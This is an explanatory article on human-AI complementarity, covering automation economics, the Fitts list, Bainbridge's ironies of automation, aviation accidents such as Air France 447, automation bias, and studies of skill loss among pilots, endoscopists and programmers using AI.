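# Human-AI complementarity: why more capable AI can raise the demand for skilled operators

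## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do more, or be worth more, together than apart. It is a recent form of an older observation about automation. When a machine takes over part of a job, the part left to people may require more skill than the whole job did before. If so, better machines could make skilled operators more valuable. A skilled operator is someone who uses trained judgment to direct an automated system, check and correct its output, or take over from it. Pilots are skilled operators, and so are programmers who review an AI's code.

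Accounting clerks went through this kind of change long before today's AI. According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), clerks forty years ago recorded transactions, reconciled statements and compiled financial reports. Software then took over the filing and basic arithmetic, while clerks kept the complicated reconciliations and problem-solving. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the research paper behind that essay, reports that the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

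### Effort, error and expertise

People often confuse three claims when they discuss cases like this one. The claim about effort is that better automation need not reduce the amount of human work. The claim about error is that it need not reduce mistakes. The claim about expertise is that it can raise the demand for what skilled people know. The accounting clerks are evidence mainly about expertise. Their number fell by a third, so the human effort spent on American bookkeeping probably fell too, and Autor and Thompson did not count bookkeeping mistakes.

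The operating theatre offers a better example for effort. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, use the word "irony" for a solution that enlarges its problem, a usage they take from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation. One of their cases is a 1996 study of anaesthetists who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Staff had to set up the display before every operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and brought up that window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although it appeared only after this setup. This is a single case, and a better design might have removed the extra work, but the designers had not planned for that work.

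Errors can also persist when the machine is accurate. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) describe an experiment in which an AI tool performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not, on average, improve their performance, because they often overruled the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. Errors can also move to a different part of the system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report by ten psychologists (ed. Fitts, 1951), points out that a technician who miscalibrates automatic equipment can do the same sort of damage as an operator who mishandles manual equipment.

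Claims that use "need not" or "can" are weak, so one sound example is enough to justify them. None of these cases shows that automation usually fails to save work or prevent mistakes, and plainly it often does both. An employer or a safety regulator would want to know when it fails to do so.

### Skill, pay and numbers

"Demand for skilled operators" can mean the skill each operator needs, the pay that skill earns, or the number of operators employed. For accounting clerks, skill and pay rose while the number employed fell.

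The opposite happened to stock and inventory clerks. Handheld scanners and inventory software took over tracking and pricing, which had once required training, leaving clerks mostly with counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson estimate that employment in the occupation grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million between 1980 and 2018, while average real pay fell from $14.30 an hour to $12.43. Computers had automated routine tasks in both occupations, but the outcomes differed because the automated tasks were of different kinds.

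Autor and Thompson's explanation starts from the fact that a job is a bundle of tasks. A worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so the hardest one determines who qualifies. If software removes the easy tasks, the remaining workers spend their time on the hard ones, fewer candidates qualify, and pay rises. Removing the hard tasks opens the job to more people and lowers pay. They found the same pattern across 303 American occupations, with pay and employment moving in opposite directions as the required expertise changed.

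The clerks' pay rose for what economists call a supply-side reason, that fewer people could do the work, so the rise does not show that employers wanted more clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of clerks may also have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. Their model excludes this by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. The growth in inventory clerks is probably due in part to online shopping as well as to scanners.

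So neither occupation is an example of the strongest version of the claim, in which automation raises skill, pay and employment together. That would also require another condition, such as customers buying much more of the product when its price falls.

An occupation can also change direction over time. Autor and Thompson point to Amazon's warehouses, where inventory systems first took most of the thinking out of the job. The company now plans to use robots in place of more than half a million warehouse jobs, and the remaining jobs may become scarcer but more technical and better paid.

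### Two meanings of complementarity

People who test AI tools and people who study labour markets both use the word "complementarity", for different things.

In tests of AI tools, complementarity is a matter of accuracy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, count a person and an AI as complementary on a set of cases if their joint error is lower than the error of either one alone. Other researchers call this synergy, which is the less confusing name. Augmentation requires only that the person do better with the AI than without it, even if the AI would do better still by itself.

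Suppose a doctor gets 80 diagnoses out of 100 right and an AI gets 90. If the doctor gets 86 right with the AI's help, that is augmentation without synergy, and the hospital would be more accurate using the AI's answers alone. If the doctor got 93 right with the AI's help, the pair would have synergy.

Even synergy is a limited achievement. Ferrario and colleagues note that a poor doctor and a poor AI can pass the test for it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. They add that a team can pass by being more accurate, even if the person has to put more effort into monitoring the AI.

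Economic complementarity exists when better or cheaper AI raises the value of the human work that goes with it, or the demand for that work. Substitution occurs when AI does work that a person used to do and the person is no longer needed for it. Both can happen within a single job. Software replaced accounting clerks at arithmetic and, according to Autor and Thompson, made their problem-solving more valuable.

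That clerk is also an example of economic complementarity without synergy. We wouldn't expect a clerk and a spreadsheet together to add up a column more accurately than the spreadsheet alone. The spreadsheet does the sum by itself, and the clerk's pay rose because of the tasks the software did not do.

Medical diagnosis may turn out to be the reverse case. Autor and Manyika report a study of 2,133 medical cases in which physicians and AI models together were right more often than either alone. Yet Autor and Thompson predict that doctors' pay may fall as AI gets better at diagnosis, because nurse practitioners and physician assistants could then do work that only doctors can do now. They expect the medical profession to resist this change. Even if their forecast is wrong, synergy doesn't guarantee demand for the human's work. A person who raises an AI's accuracy from 99.0 to 99.1 per cent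 has achieved synergy, but few employers would pay a salary for that unless the mistakes are very expensive.

### The Fitts list and the joint cognitive system

The oldest systematic method for dividing work between people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control. In it, Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and nine colleagues compared the abilities of people with those of "present-day machines". Their eleven-entry comparison is now known as the Fitts list.

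| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
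| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it tells a designer to automate whatever machines do better and leave people the rest. But Fitts and his co-authors wrote that they could not foresee what machines engineers might build. This caution was justified, because people no longer have the advantage in several of the abilities the list assigned to them. In 1951, no machine could reason inductively, that is, work out a general rule from particular cases. Autor and Thompson regard this ability as what sets modern AI apart from earlier machines.

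*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) attributes another objection to Nehemiah Jordan, who argued in 1963 that describing a person in terms comparable to a machine's is already halfway to replacing the person with one. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing anything around it. They argued that people and computers have no fixed strengths, because each new machine changes what the people working with it are good and bad at. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list".

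de Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend it. The list is simple, it describes fairly well what engineers have in fact chosen to automate, and it gives a definite answer to the question of whether to automate a given function. The theories that critics prefer, they complain, give no such answer and are hard to test.

The best known of those theories came from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who in the early 1980s proposed a different unit of analysis. They defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and adjust what it does. A person is clearly such a system and a machine might be, but they added, in a passage that Flach (2017) quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, that a person and a machine "regarded as a whole" are definitely a cognitive system. A joint cognitive system is this combination of people and machines, which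 designers analyse and build as one unit that perceives, decides and acts.

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, criticized the typical expert system of the day, a program that asks for data and then recommends a solution. Its designers had focused on making the program usually right. They left the user to type in the data and to catch the bad answers with little help. Woods quotes a complaint about software for laying out integrated circuits. The program would only do the whole job itself, and it would finish with five wires unconnected. The engineer then had to think through the entire layout from the beginning to fix it, because nothing showed why the program had placed anything where it did.

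In this division of labour, the machine does most of the routine work and the engineer improvises at the end, but the engineer has lost the understanding that the last five wires require. This problem is clear when we look at the pair as one system, though the division looks sensible by the reasoning of the Fitts list. Woods proposed judging such systems by whether the whole performs better than either part could alone. Researchers on AI tools now apply much the same test and call it synergy.

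### The expectation that no operator will be needed

Many people expect that a sufficiently capable system will need no operator. Fitts and his colleagues already included this among their four possible futures for air traffic control. Under fully automatic control, people would only build and maintain the equipment.

Fitts himself made a serious argument for this view in 1962, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote. He argued that anyone who understands how a person performs a function should be able to build a device that performs it as well or better, so the lack of such a device "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology. The human column of the list would then only record what engineers have yet to work out. Modern AI strengthens the argument, because a system can learn a skill from examples even if nobody understands it well enough to write it down.

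Autor and Manyika call this way of thinking an automation mindset. They reply that a system which still needs an expert on standby for emergencies has not replaced the expert, and that partial automation often makes the expert's job harder. They accept that some tasks can be fully automated. People don't want a role in operating automatic gearboxes or office lifts, and Autor and Manyika think the same may eventually be true of driving. Their case for skilled operators applies only where there is residual work, meaning tasks that automation leaves to people, such as monitoring, handling exceptions and taking over.

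A partnership between humans and AI can also be temporary. In chess and Go, teams of a human and a computer, known as centaurs, for a while beat both humans and computers playing alone, but they became obsolete as the programs improved. Autor and Thompson suspect that the same may now be happening in customer service, and they take seriously the possibility that human labour will lose all its scarcity value. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

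## The work that automation leaves to the operator

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already described in general terms the problem faced by the engineer left with five unconnected wires. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, where control-room operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows on target, but she also drew examples from aircraft.

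Four years before Bainbridge's paper, operators' errors had contributed to an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for systems without operators. In a 2017 review that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts her paper among those that explained why such systems would make matters worse. He found 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, about three times as many as cited the best-known earlier paper on cockpit automation. Citation counts don't show whether a paper is right, so Strauch also compared her predictions with later accidents.

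### Taking over

Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers people unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever can be specified precisely and leaves the rest to people. They may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to how to support them in this work. Designers' own mistakes also become problems for whoever runs the plant. Bainbridge admitted that good figures on such problems were scarce, because those who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

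The autopilot of a turboprop airliner that crashed while approaching Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 could fly a precise path down to the runway but left the captain to control airspeed by hand. According to Strauch, the captain had failed two flight examinations, partly over instrument approaches, and usually let the autopilot fly them. This worked for three months of clear weather and hid the captain's existing weakness. On the day of the accident, with freezing temperatures and no view outside, the captain concentrated on the flight path, which the autopilot was holding accurately, and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

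In Bainbridge's account, the work left to the operator is mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over needs practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, say a higher temperature, they make few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Beginners overcorrect, and the temperature swings above and below the target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may again overcorrect like a beginner, and then have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from a bad adjustment.

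Operators also need to know the plant's current state, which general skill does not tell them. People who run a plant by hand take time to build up a set of predictions and decisions about it in their heads. Bainbridge noted that they might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act within seconds of an alarm has no such time. And since something is usually wrong when a takeover is needed, the ordinary actions may not work. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but may well be neither.

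Strauch found a close match in an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and another senior officer had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised its steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the wandering worse, and later left the bridge. The second mate, who knew nothing about the settings, saw the ship turning sharply and took manual control, as operators are usually advised to do. The mate's corrections made the ship swing more and more widely. It leaned 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured.

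This accident is weak evidence of how often takeovers go wrong, since Strauch chose cases that illustrate the argument. The experiments are better evidence, but their results are mixed. Strauch reports that Wickens and Kessel found people better at detecting a system's failures when they had been controlling it by hand than when they had been monitoring automatic control, as Bainbridge would expect. But Bainbridge also cites work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results when there was only one thing to control, while the autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study she cites, pilots reported that they planned more during aircraft emergencies when using the autopilot, apparently because they did not also have to fly by hand. Automation can therefore leave an operator less informed about the system but with more attention to spare for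 an emergency.

### Monitoring

People are bad at keeping their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, which makes it hard to watch an automatic system and call for help if it fails. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person, and cited research that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. In Mackworth's best-known test, volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the rare double steps. Bainbridge's conclusion that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" is too strong, because people miss more signals as time passes but do not miss all of them. Strauch's wording, that the quality of visual monitoring deteriorates after about 30 minutes, is safer. That deterioration is still a serious weakness in a plant where one missed fault could cause a disaster.

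Alarms still leave the operator with monitoring to do, because someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Having operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A supervisor called in to help may be just as out of practice as the operator. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off almost at once in a control room hundreds of miles away. The operators misread them for more than 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis. The operators restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the break.

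Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects. If a pump weakens, the controller may open a valve further, which keeps the flow on the operator's display normal. The display changes only when the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the fault may be beyond control.

Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed in this way on a flight from Taipei to San Francisco. One of its four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, and the uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder in the other direction until it reached its limit. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive, and the pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea. Investigators thought the captain could probably have prevented the dive by taking manual control soon after the engine failed.

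Bainbridge argued that a person who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore can't confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should rely on that judgment to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept.

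That argument holds for subtle errors but much less well for obvious ones. Strauch describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots relied on the automatic throttle to control airspeed and did not notice that the speed was wrong. In the 2009 crash near Amsterdam, the crew had selected 144 knots and the speed fell to 107. The pilots could have caught this by comparing the two numbers, which takes no special skill, but they did not.

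Psychologists call this kind of insufficient checking complacency. It is related to automation bias, the tendency to miss problems that a machine has not flagged and to accept its wrong output over one's own correct judgment or other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on both, which earlier work had usually treated separately, and explains both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

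Bainbridge describes a bored monitor, while the people in the complacency studies are busy and look away from the automated task because something else needs doing. Looking away is reasonable as long as the machine rarely fails. Giving a bored monitor other work may therefore replace boredom with complacency.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable and takes on more functions, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. They may not realise this. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 per cent believed Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent.

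### The takeover on Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 allows a closer test of the argument, because the flight recorders captured the takeover second by second. The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, gives the official account in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

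One copilot took manual control at once. He moved the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, to stop the aircraft rolling, and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered the aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously for 54 seconds, while the copilot kept pulling back on the stick. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the warning. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

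Much of this fits what Bainbridge wrote about takeover. The pilots had to start flying by hand when their instruments had just become unreliable, and the swings in roll resemble those of her inexperienced plant operator. The BEA attributed the excessive movements to surprise, made worse by crews' lack of practical training in high-altitude flight and by the unfamiliar control mode. The copilots had trained for stalls only in basic flying school and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. They had hardly had a chance to learn the skill they needed, so they had probably not lost it through disuse.

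They also lacked current information. The aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent speed measurements, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and did not identify the speed readings as the cause. A separate alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to recognise the warning amid the noise. The captain would have had to question the copilots at length to understand what had happened, and there was no time.

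Bainbridge's points about monitoring fit the accident badly. The copilots were paying attention. They had been discussing the weather, had just changed course because of it, and reacted immediately when the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings failed within seconds, so the autopilot had not masked a slowly developing fault.

Automation bias may have played a part. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that the nose should go up. The BEA thought it had probably influenced the copilot. But he may also have disbelieved the stall warning, which was correct. A general rule to trust the machines less would have helped him with the bars but made him more likely to dismiss the warning.

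The stall warning had its own design problem. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it went silent during the descent although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up. Bainbridge's remark about designers' errors applies here, since the warning's behaviour could only mislead a confused crew.

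Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before. The BEA found that almost all those who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant, and that none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Even so, their flights stayed close to their intended paths. Confused takeovers in this situation therefore rarely led to disaster, although they were common.

### Rare failures and the accident record

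An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice, but one whose plant almost never needs intervention gets very little and has to learn from training instead. Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

But an automated system can require more skill of its operators while their employer does less to help them develop it. Strauch points out that training is a cost that brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to go beyond what regulators require. The US Federal Aviation Administration observed in 2013 that pilots often train themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco that year required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible, and discouraged even occasional flying by hand.

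Bainbridge also recognised that some systems do not need a skilled person standing by. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, designers can make it shut down automatically. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, no operator could respond in time, so the response has to be automatic. Her argument applies mainly to systems that can't just stop and whose failures leave people some time to act, such as aircraft in flight.

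The main objection to this argument is that accidents have become much rarer as automation has spread. According to Strauch, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge's paper appeared. When Strauch wrote in 2017, the country's two most recent fatal airliner accidents were in 2009 and in 2013, the latter in San Francisco. Endsley cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013, fewer than one a year.

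Strauch's explanations for the improvement include better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training, as well as systems that warn pilots about high ground, bad weather and other aircraft. Nobody can attribute the whole trend to automation, but it is hard to conclude from these figures that automation has made flying more dangerous.

Automation can cut the number of accidents while making the remaining ones harder to handle. Suppose an airline industry has ten accidents a year, one of them caused by a failed takeover, and automation prevents eight of the other nine. Failed takeovers then cause half of all accidents instead of a tenth, although flying is five times safer. In a related pattern that the psychologist Chris Wickens has called the lumberjack effect, automation improves performance in routine situations but can lead to more catastrophic results in unusual ones, for which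 it is often ill suited.

Accident reports are also a poor guide to how often takeovers fail, because they rarely cover faults that crews handled well. The falling accident rate is a good reason to keep the automation, which Bainbridge did not propose to remove, but it doesn't show that the work left to operators has become easier.

### AI that learns and writes fluently

Endsley argues that Bainbridge's concerns apply to AI as long as people have to correct its deficiencies, and adds five ironies specific to AI. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, is out of date. In 2023 Endsley described ChatGPT as an excellent mimic that could only rephrase the information it held and predict the next words, which does not fairly describe the best systems of 2026. The other four do not depend on this claim, and Endsley expects the problems they describe to grow as AI becomes more capable.

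People find it harder to understand a system that has learned its behaviour than one that follows written rules. Even the developers often can't say which features of a situation an AI is using, and the system may change as it learns or when a company replaces it with a new version. A plant operator could at least study the controller's rules, but the user of a learning system has to work out from experience where it is reliable, and may have to do so again after an update.

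Capable AI also makes it harder for people to compensate for its limitations. They pay less attention to it and are poor judges of how much they have missed. The limitations are often hidden because they come from gaps in the training data that neither the developers nor the users know about. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence that bears on it, so a human reviewer is a less independent check than an organisation might assume.

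People usually judge information by its source, its age and any signs of conflict or doubt, but a chatbot can combine many sources into one fluent, confident answer that shows none of these. Endsley cites a test from early 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics associated with known misinformation. That figure describes an old system, but fluent prose still does little to help a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

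Bainbridge's point about time applies to only some work with AI. A driver may have seconds to take over from a self-driving system, as a pilot does from an autopilot. Someone reviewing a report, a diagnosis or a piece of code can often take an hour, and Bainbridge wrote that people working without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". The extra time makes the impossible task possible, though it may still take a lot of work. A reviewer does not need to understand how the AI wrote a program if running it is enough to show whether it works, but checking a legal opinion properly may take almost as long as writing one.

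The findings on attention probably also carry over unevenly. The half-hour limit may not apply to a person who reads AI answers all day, because reading is more active than watching a dial that rarely changes. Complacency seems to be the greater danger, because most of the answers are right and the reader has other work to do.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025) says that successful adoption of AI depends heavily on users' trust and on their ability to use AI to support their decisions. Fluent answers can win the trust of users who lack that ability. The radiologists in Autor and Manyika's example relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others, so more trust would have corrected only some of their mistakes.

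## How operators lose skill and how newcomers fail to gain it

An operator may lack a skill because it faded through disuse, or because a machine was already doing the work when the operator started, leaving no chance to learn it. Both are forms of deskilling and can look the same in an emergency, but they need different remedies. Occasional practice can restore a faded skill, while a newcomer needs full training from people who still have the skill.

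Newcomers' failure to learn takes longer to show. When a company first automates a job, it usually puts people who used to do the work by hand in charge of the machine. In those early years the machine works well and its supervisor is competent, so the company has no reason to notice that newcomers aren't gaining the same skills. Bainbridge expected the former manual operators' skills to fade, and also noted that nobody could expect the next generation to have those skills. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, similarly argues that today's productivity gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, so the gains may not last once those experts retire.

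### Pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known test of how pilots' skills fade. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots took about five hours of tests, mostly in a simulator. They had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. All had learned to fly and navigate without such help, but only two said they still sometimes practised with all the automation off, and none practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

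The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 15 per cent of occasions when flying by hand from the basic instruments, compared with 8 per cent when using the autopilot. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Navigation was much worse. Without the computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted height. Nearly all 16 still knew how to tune the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four read a descent off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend.

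Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic warnings and introduced faults in the instruments, including false airspeed readings like those that began the Air France 447 accident. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the airspeed. Fifteen still followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to last once people have learned them well, like riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who stopped flying for four months showed the same difference. This is a problem for the division of labour that Bainbridge described, because automation leaves the operator the cognitive work of keeping track of the situation and diagnosing faults.

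The study is weaker evidence of decay than it looks, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Diagnosing a failed airspeed system may be harder than holding a course, and some of the pilots may never have been good at it. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument faults in refresher training did no better than the others. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This suggests that following what the automation is doing helps preserve the skill, but inattentive pilots might make more errors anyway.

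Hand-eye skills can fade too. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting amounts of practice and training, and found that this difference significantly affected how well they flew by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their own reassuring result assumes pilots who mastered the controls first. It may no longer hold if airlines cut back that early training.

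### Doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, a colonoscopy study that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

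Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres found at least one adenoma during colonoscopies done without AI. They did so in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower in the later period (confidence interval 11 to 47 per cent).

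This before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. No centre went without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients, may have contributed. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may just have looked less carefully without the AI, and could do better by paying attention.

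A newer Norwegian trial gives some support to that milder reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors, when tested without AI, were still using it on other patients, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI altogether.

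Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors relied on the AI very little, since it did not raise their detection rate even while it was on, and so their skills were less at risk. The trial also had few doctors and no comparison group. These limits matter most for the less experienced doctors, who had about a year and a half of extra practice by the final phase. They may have learned less than they would have without AI, and the trial could not have detected this.

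### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin tested this kind of failure directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study done through a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

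The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average member of the AI group did worse than roughly three-quarters of the other group. Anthropic estimates that using AI saved only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging (finding errors in code and working out their cause), which is the skill that someone checking an AI's code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

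Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy studies, but it measured only the immediate effect. The programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks and were not tested again. They were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn more than the task required. The assistant was also an older kind of chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which do more of the work unprompted.

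In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code directly or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent finished faster and wrote more accurate code, but scored over 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did little better than the other group, despite starting from better code. The study tested how well students understood one program, which is narrower than programming skill. Novices who used the agent also submitted code as accurate as the experts' code, so an employer who looked only at the finished work could not have told them apart.

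### Using AI without losing the learning

But some experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. The students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that result is less certain. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19.

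The two experiments probably had different results because participants used their time differently. The students' test results affected their pay, and most of them used the full 35 minutes. On average, those with AI spent about as long on the work as those without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. The programmers' pay did not depend on their test results. The tasks also differed, since recalling facts about gene editing is not much like debugging.

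How people used the AI also mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
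| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been the ones who asked good questions. Contractor and Reyes saw a similar pattern with the same weakness. Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later.

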